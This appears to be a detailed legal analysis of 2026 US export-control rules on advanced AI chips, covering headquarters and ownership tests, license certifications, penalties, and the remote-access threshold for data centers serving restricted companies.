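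A company's headquarters could mean its registered address, the office where its senior managers work, or whatever place it calls its headquarters. US courts have had similar difficulty locating a corporation's "principal place of business," which the Supreme Court defined in *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010) as the place where the corporation's officers direct and coordinate its activities. That decision concerned which courts can hear a case, so it does not bind BIS here, but its definition is probably the closest to what most people mean by a headquarters.

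"Ultimate parent" could mean the company with most of the shares, the one with most of the votes, or the one that can appoint the directors. These are usually the same company, but a founder's special shares or an agreement between investors can make them different.

The chip industry wanted a simpler test. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2024) told BIS that overseas markets make up more than 80 percent of US semiconductor sales, so its members would have to apply the test to many customers. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Asked to Hold off on Cloud Export Controls, Clarify Chip Rules* (2024), the association said any requirement to determine a company's headquarters should be "clear, simple, and straightforward to assess."

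Lenovo, a computer maker with main offices in Beijing and North Carolina, asked BIS to exempt companies whose daily operations are not directed from a restricted country, even if their ultimate parent is there. It also pointed out that more multinationals now have headquarters in two or more countries. Read literally, BIS's test would include a company with one of its two headquarters in Beijing. Lenovo's alternative would be fairer to a subsidiary that runs itself, but the parent can start directing that subsidiary later, and an exporter has little chance of finding out.

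SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, suggested limiting the test to companies with a majority owner headquartered in a restricted country, with guidance on holding companies. This test would be easier to apply but also easier to avoid, because a Chinese group could sell its stake down to 50 percent and keep control through a contract.

A parent's status can also change without the parent moving. Cyprus, a popular place for holding companies, was still on BIS's printed D:5 list in late 2023. But the State Department, whose list takes precedence, had suspended its restrictions on Cyprus for a year. BIS therefore described Cyprus as "effectively removed," so a Cypriot parent did not bring its subsidiaries into scope, at least for that year.

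### How a 50 percent rule differs

In September 2025, BIS adopted an ownership-percentage test for a different purpose. The Entity List and some other US blacklists restrict companies by name. Nixon Peabody's *BIS issues Affiliates Rule* (2025) explains that these restrictions had not previously applied to a listed company's legally distinct subsidiaries unless BIS had listed them too. The new affiliates rule would extend the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) notes that the calculation counts direct and indirect stakes and combines those held by different listed parties.

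Suppose three listed Chinese companies own 20, 20 and 10 percent of a data center company in Japan, and its Japanese founder owns the rest. Their stakes add up to 50 percent, so the affiliates rule would cover the company. The ultimate-parent test probably would not, because no Chinese company is its parent. If a single unlisted Chinese company owned the whole business instead, the ultimate-parent test would cover it, but the affiliates rule would not, because it would have no listed owner.

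Mondaq's *BIS institutes 50 percent ownership rule for listed entities* reports that BIS added guidelines to the EAR to help exporters apply the percentage test, and asked for comments on the 50 percent threshold.

The affiliates rule is not currently in force. BIS suspended it on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade deal with China. The suspension was due to end a year later, but BIS extended it through January 10, 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). In the meantime, BIS is again treating legally distinct subsidiaries separately, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*.

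The suspension of the affiliates rule could matter more for remote users in China than for purchases of AI chips. Purchases by a blacklisted Chinese company's subsidiaries need a license anyway under the ultimate-parent test, but applicants for case-by-case review must rule out access by prohibited parties. While the suspension lasts, an unlisted Shanghai subsidiary of a company on the Entity List is apparently not a prohibited party merely because of its owner. An applicant could therefore name it as a remote user and still meet that condition, although officials could refuse the license. If BIS lets the rule return in January, the subsidiary would become a prohibited party.

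### Ownership and control in the November 2026 rule

In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security called on data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. This is much broader than the ultimate-parent test because it includes small stakes as well as controlling ones, and "persons" presumably includes individual investors.

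BIS did not require a license for every such stake, however. For data centers, the requirement still depends on whether a customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a restricted country. The data center should find out about a 5 percent shareholder in Shanghai, but that stake alone does not make the customer a restricted company. Discovering a large Chinese stake could still affect the result indirectly, because it gives an exporter more reason to suspect a Chinese parent, and a high probability is enough for "knowledge" under the EAR. The reference to "control" also suggests that BIS would consider more than the number of shares when deciding who the parent is.

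Since November 19, the same rule has also generally required a license to export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever owns the buyer. Morrison Foerster explains that companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. BIS uses the same undefined terms, "headquartered" and "ultimate parent," in both the exemption and the restriction. A US-headquartered subsidiary of a Chinese group could meet the exemption's literal wording but would still need a license because of its Chinese parent.

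### Five difficult company structures

In a country such as Japan, where most buyers don't need a license for these chips, a buyer may need one solely because of the ultimate-parent test. The same test determines whether a company renting chips there counts as a restricted customer of the data center.

The easiest case is a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary that wants to buy or rent chips in Japan. It is a restricted company because its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. This is true even if all its managers are Singaporean, or if the group owns it through a Dutch company and an Irish one. The diligence in the November rule may help a seller find the parent, but it does not change whether the subsidiary is restricted.

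The headquarters of a Cayman Islands holding company run from Beijing is harder to determine. This structure is common, and Alibaba and ByteDance, for example, both have holding companies registered there. Suppose such a company owns a Japanese subsidiary that buys chips. If headquarters means the registered address, the ultimate parent is headquartered in the Cayman Islands, which are not in Country Group D:5, and the subsidiary doesn't need a license. If it means the place where the managers work, the parent is headquartered in Beijing and the subsidiary needs a license.

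The second answer is almost certainly right. BIS wrote "headquartered," not "incorporated," and the first answer would exempt foreign data centers belonging to some of China's largest internet companies. BIS was worried about such data centers in 2023. The November rule's reference to indirect control also supports the second answer, but probably wasn't needed.

The test does not give a clear answer for a 50-50 joint venture. Suppose a Chinese cloud company and a Japanese telecom company each own half of an operator headquartered in Osaka. The operator might have two ultimate parents, or none. SIIA's majority test would exclude it, because neither owner has more than half. The affiliates rule's threshold of "50 percent or more" would include it if BIS applied that threshold to Chinese ownership in general. The rule itself would apply only if the Chinese partner were a listed party and BIS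 ended the rule's suspension.

The answer would probably depend on other facts about the venture, such as whether the Chinese partner chooses the chief executive or has the casting vote on the board. Either right would make the partner look much more like a parent, and diligence under the November rule makes it harder for a seller to overlook such rights. If control really is equal, a cautious seller would apply for a license or ask BIS for an advisory opinion. Even if the venture is not a restricted company, its Chinese owner is, so any computing the venture rents to that owner would count under the November rule.

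A founder can change the result by moving the company's headquarters abroad, if the move is real. Suppose a Beijing start-up creates a new parent company in Singapore, and its senior managers move there to run the business. The ultimate parent is now headquartered in Singapore, and the founder's Chinese citizenship is irrelevant. If the managers stay in Beijing and the Singapore office does little more than receive mail, the company is in the same position as the Cayman holding company. Many real cases would fall in between, perhaps with the chief executive in Singapore and most of the engineers in Beijing.

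The test's largest weakness may be its treatment of those engineers. BIS's hypothetical company located in China but headquartered in the United States suggests that a Beijing office can share its group's foreign headquarters. If so, a successful move could take the engineers out of scope too, even if they kept doing the same work on chips in Japan. They would still belong on the January list if their Beijing office rented H200s in China. The November diligence could affect this case if the founder still lives in Beijing and owns most of the shares, because a person in China would then control the company. But a person is not a "parent company," so under the wording of the license test, the relevant headquarters would still be the one in Singapore.

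Finally, suppose a private equity fund managed in Tokyo owns a Japanese data center company, and Chinese insurers supplied 60 percent of the fund's money. The manager of such a fund usually controls the companies the fund buys, and the investors have little say over them. The test would therefore probably treat the data center company as Japanese. If the manager were in Shanghai and all the investors were in Europe, the test would probably treat the company as Chinese, as long as the fund counts as a parent company.

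The November rule makes the most difference to the seller's work in this case. The insurers' investment counts as at least indirect ownership, so the seller should try to identify them, although funds often keep their investors' names confidential. Their investment alone would not make the data center company a restricted company. But if one of them also had the right to replace the manager or veto major decisions, the seller would have to consider whether the real parent was in China.

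## What applicants certify about customer checks, and what makes it binding

Besides naming the required remote users, an applicant must certify who will not use the chips. The January 2026 rule also requires it to describe how the data center checks its customers and to vouch for what the operator will do with models trained there. The applicant has to rely on the operator for most of this information.

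### What the applicant certifies

The applicant must confirm that no one will give remote access to companies on the Entity List, parties under certain US financial sanctions, military end users or military-intelligence end users. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that these sanctions include those the Treasury Department uses to block a party's property. An operator can look up Entity List companies and sanctioned parties by name, but a name search isn't enough to identify military end users, because the EAR define them by what they do. The definition includes armed forces, police and any organization that works to support military uses. BIS publishes a list of some military end users, but a company can be one without appearing on it. For example, a university laboratory that designs sonar for the Chinese navy might qualify, even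 if nothing about its name would make an operator suspicious.

The ban on remote access does not mention weapons developers, but this probably makes little difference because the applicant separately confirms that the chips are not for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. A missile designer that rented the chips would still be using them for missiles, even if another company owned them.

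The applicant must also get a description of the operator's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures and send it to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS wrote in the preamble that the operator will use "rigorous" procedures, but the regulation only requires a description. Covington interprets the requirement as a duty to show that the procedures are "sufficiently robust." Officials may well treat it that way, since they can refuse a license if the procedures look weak. But BIS set no minimum standard, and did not require the operator to see a customer's company registration, trace its owners or repeat the checks after the customer signs up. An operator that only compares names with the blacklists could meet the requirement by describing that honestly.

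The procedures also need only address prohibited uses and parties. The list of remote users depends partly on each customer's ultimate parent, but the applicant does not have to explain how the operator identifies that parent.

If the operator rents out the chips, the applicant must "verify" that the operator complies with the ban on prohibited parties and will keep two other commitments, on model weights and algorithms. The Bureau of Industry and Security lets the applicant do this "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary," so a signed letter from the operator would probably be enough.

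The commitment on weights makes the user list harder to get around. Without it, an operator could leave a company off the list, train a model for a named customer and then give the unnamed company the weights. BIS barred the operator from transferring weights to a recipient "not previously disclosed on the license or without authorization from BIS." BIS probably meant that the operator needs permission only if the recipient is undisclosed, although the "or," read literally, would require permission for every transfer, even to a named customer.

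The applicant doesn't have to list, for example, a French company whose staff in Paris rent chips in Shanghai. But if the applicant leaves the company off, the operator apparently can't give it the weights of the company's own model without asking BIS. The simplest solution is to list every customer.

It is also unclear who makes the commitment. BIS applied it to the ultimate consignee or any "Infrastructure-as-a-Service end user," which could mean another company that rents out the chips or a customer that rents them. ArentFox Schiff's summary applies it only to companies that provide the service, which fits the rest of BIS's paragraph better. In that case, a named start-up could download its weights and then sell them to anyone, or publish them online, without breaking the operator's commitment. If the commitment also applied to customers, publishing the weights would break it, because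 undisclosed users could then get them. It is also uncertain whether the operator's own commitment covers downloads, because cloud customers normally copy their own files and an operator could argue that it hadn't transferred anything.

Under the commitment on algorithms, the operator must not "directly or indirectly" give prohibited parties remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips, which presumably means any trained model. BIS set no time limit or minimum model size, so the commitment would apparently still apply in 2030 to a small model trained on H200s in 2026, even if the operator had moved the model to other chips. If a start-up runs a public chatbot on the operator's machines and an engineer at an Entity List company opens an account for work, the operator has arguably given that company indirect access. Yet the operator has no practical way of knowing who uses the chatbot.

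Finally, the applicant must describe the data center's physical security. Guards and cameras can stop someone from removing servers, but they don't control who logs in. The paragraph does not mention cybersecurity, although a prohibited party could use the chips remotely with a stolen password.

### From a customer's name to a decision

The data center operator first has to find out who its customers are, where they are and who their ultimate parents are. BIS seems to assume that the operator already knows this or can ask, because the operator signs the contracts and sends the bills. But BIS requires the applicant to obtain the names. If an operator in Shenzhen refuses to answer, the main consequence is that the applicant can't complete its certification and faces a presumption of denial.

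The applicant then files the names through SNAP-R, BIS's online licensing system. BIS assumes that someone in the transaction knows the customers, but not that the applicant does. The applicant still can't safely repeat an answer it has reason to doubt, because the EAR's ban on false and misleading statements has no exception for statements that came from someone else.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and other agencies then assess the names. Under *Part 750*, its rules for processing applications, BIS considers the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. Within nine days it must decide on the application, ask for more information or refer the application to other agencies. Those agencies have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and BIS treats an agency that misses the deadline as having no objection. If the agencies disagree, the dispute can go through three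 committees and up to the president. The whole process should take no more than 90 days, not counting certain delays.

This screening works only if officials recognize the names or can find out more about them. They would recognize a well-known military contractor, but a company set up last month might not match anything in their records, and the list does not have to include its address or owners.

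BIS can also order a pre-license check to verify who the recipient is and whether the statements in the application are true. If the recipient or its government prevents the check, officials take that into account. The recipient here is the data center, and *Part 750* does not make clear whether the check would cover the companies that rent from it.

If BIS intends to refuse the license, it must send the applicant a letter stating its legal grounds and any changes that would make it reconsider. It must also give its specific reasons, as far as national security allows. The applicant has 20 days to respond. If the only problem is one customer, the operator could agree to drop that customer.

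BIS can instead approve the license with conditions, such as a limit on how many chips one customer may rent. The applicant, now the licensee, must give the operator these conditions in writing and, if the license requires it, get the operator's written acknowledgment. BIS then relies on the operator to control its customers and follow an American license that it received from its supplier.

### How much checking BIS expected

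The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it will "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications, "using any methods it deems appropriate." The rule does not name the methods or specify which elements are relevant. The bureau could use pre-license checks and intelligence, as it can for other applications. It also required an independent laboratory to test the performance of sample chips from every shipment. It did not require an independent auditor to test the operator's customer checks, although a customer's identity is much harder to establish than a chip's speed.

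BIS's estimate of 28.3 hours of paperwork for 100 more applications, or 17 minutes each, also suggests that it did not expect much work. It put the standard license application alone at 29.7 minutes:

100 × 29.7 minutes = 2,970 minutes = 49.5 hours

The 28.3 hours would therefore not be enough to fill in 100 standard applications, even if the certifications took no time. BIS added that the extra work fell within its existing estimates. It probably treated the number as a formality, rather than deciding that an applicant could check a data center's customers in 17 minutes. Still, if BIS had expected applicants to investigate every customer thoroughly, it would presumably have noticed that the estimate was far too low.

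The consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal's *BIS Revises Review Policy for H200 AI Chip Exports* (2026) predicts a much more demanding process. It tells companies to expect "intensive scrutiny" and to prepare controls that they can prove are working, including identity checks, logs of who uses the chips and continuous monitoring. It also considers strict license conditions almost certain. The firm sells help with these applications, so it has a reason to emphasize how hard they are. The regulation does not require logs or continuous monitoring, but officials can demand more than it requires before they approve a license, so the firm's prediction could still be right.

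### Changes after approval

BIS did not expressly require applicants to update the user list after it approves their license. The EAR's rule on continuing statements may still require them to report an important new customer, such as one that takes more than half of the chips. If so, BIS's *Part 764*, which covers enforcement, requires them to report it in writing and "immediately" on receiving information that would alert "a reasonably prudent person" to the change.

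The operator may have this duty as well as the applicant. Part 764 forbids false statements that a person makes "indirectly through any other person," and an operator that supplies names for an application has arguably made a statement to BIS through the applicant. This reading would be sensible because the operator always knows when it signs a new customer, and the applicant often doesn't. The duty would be harder to enforce against a company in China.

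*Part 750* also requires an applicant to get a replacement license for any change to the license beyond a list of minor ones, such as a lower price or a new address for the consignee in the same country. Adding a remote user is not on the list, but it requires a replacement license only if the remote users are part of the license. BIS could argue that they are, because a license normally covers only the parties and end uses in the application. The operator could reply that the export was complete when the chips arrived, and that under BIS's 2009 opinion, renting the chips to someone new is not another export.

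The operator's argument is fairly convincing for chips already in the data center but much weaker for chips that have not left the United States. Licenses normally last four years, so an applicant might ship a large order in several batches. If it learns of a major new customer between batches, it should tell BIS before sending the next batch.

BIS can remove most of this doubt by making regular updates a condition of the license. Such a condition might not last as long as the chips, though. If BIS later stops requiring a license to export H200s to China, operators will no longer have to follow the conditions on earlier licenses.

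### Penalties

An applicant that leaves out the certification risks only a presumption of denial. A false certification is more serious because, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's licensing rules, a license is void from the day of issue if the application contained a false or misleading statement or concealed a material fact. Every shipment under that license would then have been an unlicensed export.

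The wording applies even if the applicant did not know the statement was false. An honest applicant could therefore lose its license because the operator hid a customer. BIS would presumably punish that applicant less severely than one that took part in the lie, or not at all.

BIS can also revoke any license without notice and order the return of a shipment in transit. It has much less power over chips already in use, because revoking a license doesn't switch them off. However, anyone who uses or services the chips knowing they were exported illegally commits a separate violation.

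The maximum civil penalty is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. The dollar amount is from *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* in eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, as of August 2026. Agencies normally raise such amounts every year, but Vought (2026) told them in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, a White House budget office memo, to keep the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had prevented officials from producing the necessary inflation data.

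For a large chip order, the maximum penalty depends much more on the transaction's value than on the fixed amount. If H200s cost $30,000 each, an order of 2,000 would be worth $60 million, and the maximum penalty for exporting them illegally would be twice that, or $120 million.

David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, argued in February 2026 that the maximum penalties were too low, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. BIS had just announced a $252 million settlement with the chip equipment maker Applied Materials, an amount Peters described as the statutory maximum. BIS had also penalized Exyte Management $1.5 million for failing to prevent in-country transfers to companies on the Entity List. That case is closer to a data center operator's position because it concerned what happened to goods after they arrived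 abroad. The *ECRA Penalty Increase Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from June 2026, would raise the maximum to $1.2 million or four times the transaction's value.

Willful violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. A company that reports its own violation before the government learns of it can usually expect a smaller civil penalty. If a company finds a significant violation and deliberately doesn't report it, BIS counts that against the company.

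Fines and prison terms are hard to impose on a Chinese operator with no staff or assets in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security can instead issue a denial order, which can cut a company off from all goods covered by the EAR. This would be a serious threat to an operator that wants more American chips or spare parts, but less so to one that has already bought everything it needs.

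Liability is less certain for the commitments about future conduct. Suppose an operator honestly promises in March not to transfer weights to undisclosed users, then changes its mind in July. Its statement was true in March, although it should have reported the change. BIS can avoid this problem by making the promise a license condition, because breaking a condition is a violation whatever the operator originally intended.

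### An invented application

The companies in this example are invented. Alder Systems, an American server maker, applies to export 2,000 H200s to Lantern Cloud, a data center operator in Shenzhen. Lantern has already signed up five customers for the chips.

| Customer | Chips | On the list? | What Alder can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up in Shenzhen | 1,200 | Yes | Its share of the chips, and its plan to train a large language model |
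| German carmaker's subsidiary in Shanghai | 100 | Yes | What it will use the chips for |
| French drug company, working from Paris | 200 | No | Its name |
| Unlisted Beijing subsidiary of an Entity List company | 300 | Yes | The name of its parent |
| Reseller in Singapore with no Chinese parent | 200 | Unclear | The names of its customers, if BIS accepts the reseller as the end user |

Alder has to submit at least three names. It also certifies that no prohibited party will get remote access and that Lantern will keep the commitments on weights and algorithms. It attaches Lantern's descriptions of its KYC procedures and physical security. Even if all of this were true, officials wouldn't know that one start-up was going to train a large language model on 60 percent of the chips.

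Alder would be wise to name the French company too. Otherwise, Lantern may need BIS's permission to give the company the weights of its own model.

The Beijing subsidiary is the customer most likely to delay the license. It is apparently not a prohibited party while BIS's suspension of the affiliates rule lasts, but officials might recognize its parent and offer to approve the license only if Lantern drops the subsidiary. If they don't recognize the parent and the suspension ends in January 2027, Lantern would probably have to close the account, because Alder has certified that prohibited parties will not get access.

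Suppose the Singapore reseller's main customer is a Chinese military institute. Lantern checked the reseller against the blacklists, found nothing and stopped there, as it had told Alder it would. Lantern described its KYC procedures accurately, but Alder's certification that no military end user would get access was false, so the license could be void even though neither company lied. If Lantern had known about the institute, it would also have made a false statement through Alder, and BIS could seek penalties against it.

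Six months after the chips arrive, the start-up runs out of money, and a robotics company in Chengdu takes over its 1,200 chips. This change is probably big enough for Lantern to report. Alder has nothing to report until it hears about the new customer, and Lantern has little commercial reason to tell Alder.

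## Which data centers need a license to serve restricted companies

Alder has to disclose some of Lantern's customers only because the policy for exporting H200s to Shenzhen requires it. If Lantern were instead a Japanese company with a data center in Osaka, Alder could have shipped the same chips there without a license before November 2026, and Lantern could have rented them all to the Shenzhen start-up. BIS would have received no application and no list of users.

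BIS added § 744.24 to the EAR in November 2026 to cover rentals like this. A company now needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center that supplies more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to restricted companies. This requirement applies regardless of the data center's nationality.

### Which chips and data centers the rule covers

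The Bureau of Industry and Security attached the license requirement to hardware, specifically chips "destined for use in data centers" that provide remote access, although a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), describes the rule as treating remote access itself as an export. A data center that buys no more chips and keeps using its old ones as before has arguably exported and transferred nothing.

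Read literally, the requirement covers every controlled chip going to a data center above the threshold, including chips that no restricted company will use. If an Osaka data center rents 1,000 H200s to a Chinese company, its supplier would need a license to deliver another 500 for a Japanese bank. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they sell to restricted companies from the rest. An operator that did so could keep most of its future purchases outside the requirement.

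The rule covers chips in both performance classes, computers that contain them, other products with the same capabilities, and related software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

It also has no de minimis level. Under the EAR's ordinary de minimis rules, a product made abroad can escape US control if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value, usually no more than 25 percent. For example, a Korean company that builds a $10 million computing system with $2 million of controlled American parts, a 20 percent share, might normally be able to sell it to a Japanese data center without considering the EAR. Morrison Foerster explains that a seller can't use this exemption if anyone in the supply chain knows of the restricted use. AI chips usually account for most of an AI server's price, so the change probably matters less for ordinary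 AI servers than for systems where controlled parts are a smaller share of the value.

The rule applies only if the customer, or the customer's ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The data center can be in Japan, Norway or anywhere else abroad. Some early reports got this wrong, including Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, which describes the rule as restricting exports to data centers in countries under US arms embargoes.

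"Wherever located" presumably includes China. In the invented application, Lantern rents 1,500 H200s, with a total TPP of about 23.7 million, to the Shenzhen start-up and the Beijing subsidiary. Alder would therefore seem to need a license under § 744.24 as well as under the older rules for China. The § 744.24 requirement adds little at the time of export, since Alder has to apply anyway, but it could matter if Lantern changes its customers later.

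Chips delivered to data centers in the United States remain outside the controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. By the same reasoning, a Beijing company can apparently rent 10,000 B200s in Texas without anyone needing an export license for the chips, whereas the operator would need one if the same chips were in Osaka. This result is strange if BIS is concerned with what the company does with the computing, but it follows from using export law to regulate a service.

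### What a seller has to know

The seller needs a license only if it has knowledge of the restricted use at the time of the transaction. Being aware that such use is highly probable counts as knowledge, so a seller can have it without having seen a contract. If a new operator in Osaka has one announced customer, based in Hangzhou, and orders 5,000 B200s, the seller would struggle to argue that it did not know who would use them.

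A seller also can't protect itself by avoiding the question. BIS's general guidance warns exporters against "self-blinding," or discouraging a customer from sharing awkward information. Under the November rule, data centers and chip exporters are also expected to conduct "robust due diligence." *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia told its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits. An operator that received this warning would find it harder to claim later that it never considered where its customers came from.

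But a seller can check a buyer carefully and still miss a restricted customer. If the buyer provides a plausible list of Japanese customers and the seller has no reason to doubt it, the seller probably doesn't have knowledge and doesn't need a license. The operator usually knows much more than the seller about who rents the chips, so it can be in violation even when the seller is not.

### Direct and indirect access

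The rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power provided "to or for" a restricted company. This is broader than the January list requirement, which covers customers that rent chips through IaaS and doesn't settle how to treat resellers.

Under § 744.24, if a Singaporean company rents 1,000 B200s in Osaka and sublets them all to a Beijing start-up, the start-up has indirect access and its use counts toward the threshold. If the data center operator doesn't know about the sublease, it may not need a license, but once it finds out, it can't rely on the reseller's nationality.

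The word "for" seems to cover more than direct access. A restricted company might give its data to a Singaporean contractor and pay it to train a model and send back the finished weights. The company's employees would never log in to the servers, but the contractor would still be using the chips for the company, and the result would be much the same as if the company had rented them itself. BIS probably chose the phrase with such arrangements in mind.

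It is less clear how to treat a restricted company that only sends queries to another company's model. BIS's stated aim includes stopping restricted companies from "running" advanced models as well as training them, and the phrase "indirect access" could cover queries. However, a model provider serves many customers from the same machines, so it would be difficult to measure how much TPP each customer used. I don't expect BIS to count ordinary chatbot accounts. It is more likely to count a company that pays a provider to reserve 400 B200s for its queries, because that company has access to the chips in much the same way as if it had rented them.

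The location of the restricted company's own users doesn't seem to matter. If a Chinese company rents chips in Osaka to run a chatbot for people in Mexico, the company is still the one receiving the computing.

### Counting to 12 million

The arithmetic is simple once the operator knows which chips to count. The H200's TPP is 15,832:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

An operator can therefore supply 757 H200s to restricted companies without exceeding the threshold, but not 758.

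Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, performs about 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second:

TPP = 4,500 × 8 = 36,000

For the later B300, the highest result comes from 4-bit operations, of which it performs about 13,500 trillion per second:

TPP = 13,500 × 4 = 54,000

| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips without exceeding the threshold | Their total TPP | Total with one more chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
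| H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 11,984,824 | 12,000,656 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 11,988,000 | 12,024,000 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 11,988,000 | 12,042,000 |

Operators commonly buy these chips in servers of eight. If each customer rents whole servers, the practical limits would be 94 servers of H200s, 41 of B200s or 27 of B300s.

The operator has to decide whether to add its restricted customers' chips together or count each customer's separately. In its explanation of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers to access for "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H200s in the same data center. Their combined TPP is 15,832,000, but each start-up's is only 1,583,200. The operator needs a license if BIS adds the customers together, but not if it counts each one separately. The word "aggregate" suggests adding them together,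 although it could mean adding up only the chips that one customer uses. Until BIS clarifies this, an operator would be unwise to assume that it can serve an unlimited number of small restricted customers.

TPP also measures speed, not total computing. A Chinese company that rents 10,000 H200s for one month is far above the threshold during that month, and gets as much computing as about 833 H200s would provide in a year. A company that rents 757 H200s for ten years gets about nine times as much computing but never exceeds the threshold.

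It is harder to decide how many chips count in a shared cluster, where a customer might be allowed to run jobs on any of 5,000 chips but never use more than 500 at once. Since the rule refers to "access," BIS could argue that all 5,000 count. The operator could reply that only 500 do, which seems the more sensible measure if the software enforces that limit.

### Linked data centers

Morrison Foerster explains that BIS also adds up access across "linked data centers," meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold just by splitting a cluster between two buildings. Digital links can be enough, so the buildings don't have to be next to each other.

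For example, an operator might rent a Chinese company 500 H200s in Osaka and another 500 in Seoul. If the operator's software treats the two sites as one pool and moves jobs between them, the company has access to 1,000 linked chips, with a total TPP of about 15.8 million. If each site has its own system and contract, both sites are apparently below the threshold.

Most data centers are connected to others through the internet. BIS can't sensibly mean that every such connection creates a link, and the phrase "unified whole" suggests that it doesn't. A large cloud company that copies customer files between regions but runs each computing cluster separately is a less clear case. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of aggregation to be key issues in public comments.

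### What a cluster below the threshold could train

A company that stays just below the threshold can still do a lot. Suppose it rents 757 H200s for a year and runs them continuously, using 16-bit arithmetic. The H200 performs about 989.5 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. Real training runs never reach the theoretical maximum, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. If they average 40 percent of it, the year's computation is:

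757 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 31,536,000 ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations

The 40 percent is an assumption, and a badly run cluster might reach only half of that. A company that trained mainly with 8-bit arithmetic could in principle get close to twice as much computation. The result is almost the same for 333 B200s, because they have nearly the same total TPP. It is about a third lower for 222 B300s training at 16 bits, because the B300's higher TPP comes from 4-bit operations, which don't help with 16-bit training.

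DeepSeek's V3 model gives a better idea of what this amount of computing is worth. The Chinese company reported using about 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s to train it, before its release in December 2024. The H800 has about the same arithmetic speed as the H200. At that rate, 757 H200s could repeat the training in about five months:

2,788,000 ÷ 757 ≈ 3,683 hours ≈ 153 days

V3 was one of the best openly available models when it came out. DeepSeek's figure did not include earlier research and failed experiments, so developing a comparable model from scratch would take longer. But a company starting today can draw on two years of published improvements in training methods.

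The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Under the same assumptions, the H200 cluster would need more than ten years to do that much computation. The licensing threshold therefore seems low enough to stop a restricted company from training a model of that size at one data center without a license, but too high to stop it from training a smaller but useful one.

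### Renting from several sites

The single-site estimate matters less if a company can rent from many operators. Ten unrelated data centers could each supply it with 757 H200s without exceeding the threshold. The company would then have 7,570 chips with a total TPP of about 120 million. In a year, they could perform about 9.4 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for model weights.

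Training one model across all ten sites would be difficult. In ordinary training, the chips exchange large amounts of data after every small adjustment to the model, and connections between distant sites are much slower than those inside a cluster. Methods such as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo exchange data less often, but they still require the sites to coordinate.

That coordination could also make the sites "linked." If the customer joins the sites with its own software, they arguably share workloads as a unified whole, even though the ten operators don't know of each other. BIS's definition seems to concern how the facilities are networked, and doesn't clearly settle whether a customer can create the link. Each operator could also say it lacked knowledge, since it saw only its own 757 chips.

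Other uses need much less coordination. A company can run a separate copy of a finished model at each site, or use each site for different experiments. It can also train a model at one site while the others generate practice problems and attempted solutions for it. A restricted company could therefore serve a popular model through ten operators with little technical difficulty. The main drawbacks would be commercial, such as having to negotiate ten contracts and probably paying more for each.

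### Changes after the chips arrive

The January list covers the customers an operator expects at the time of the license application. Section 744.24 also covers customers who arrive later, by treating the change of use as an in-country transfer.

Suppose an operator in Osaka buys 5,000 B200s in January 2027 for Japanese customers. In June, a Chinese company asks to rent 400 of them, which have a total TPP of 14.4 million. Although the chips won't move, their use will change, so the operator must get a license before it provides the service. The seller did nothing wrong if it didn't know about the Chinese customer in January. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies even if the current holder of the chips was not a party to the original sale, so a company that bought them second-hand has the same duty.

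An operator can also cross the threshold without signing a new customer. If a Chinese group buys a Singaporean company that already rents 400 B200s in Osaka, that customer becomes a restricted company. The operator then "starts providing" computing to it as a restricted company, even though the contract and machines are unchanged. To catch such changes, the operator will need to check its customers' ownership periodically.

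This part of the rule doesn't depend on BIS keeping a list up to date, because the operator's own conduct triggers the license requirement. But BIS may not find out if an operator ignores the requirement, because the operator is abroad and already has the chips, so nobody at a border will ask for a license.

### Existing providers and the 90-day deadline

The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, the day the Federal Register published it. Existing providers have a separate 90-day deadline. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) wrongly reported that the rule itself would take effect in 90 days, and Johnson wrongly applied the 90 days to companies with pending chip sales.

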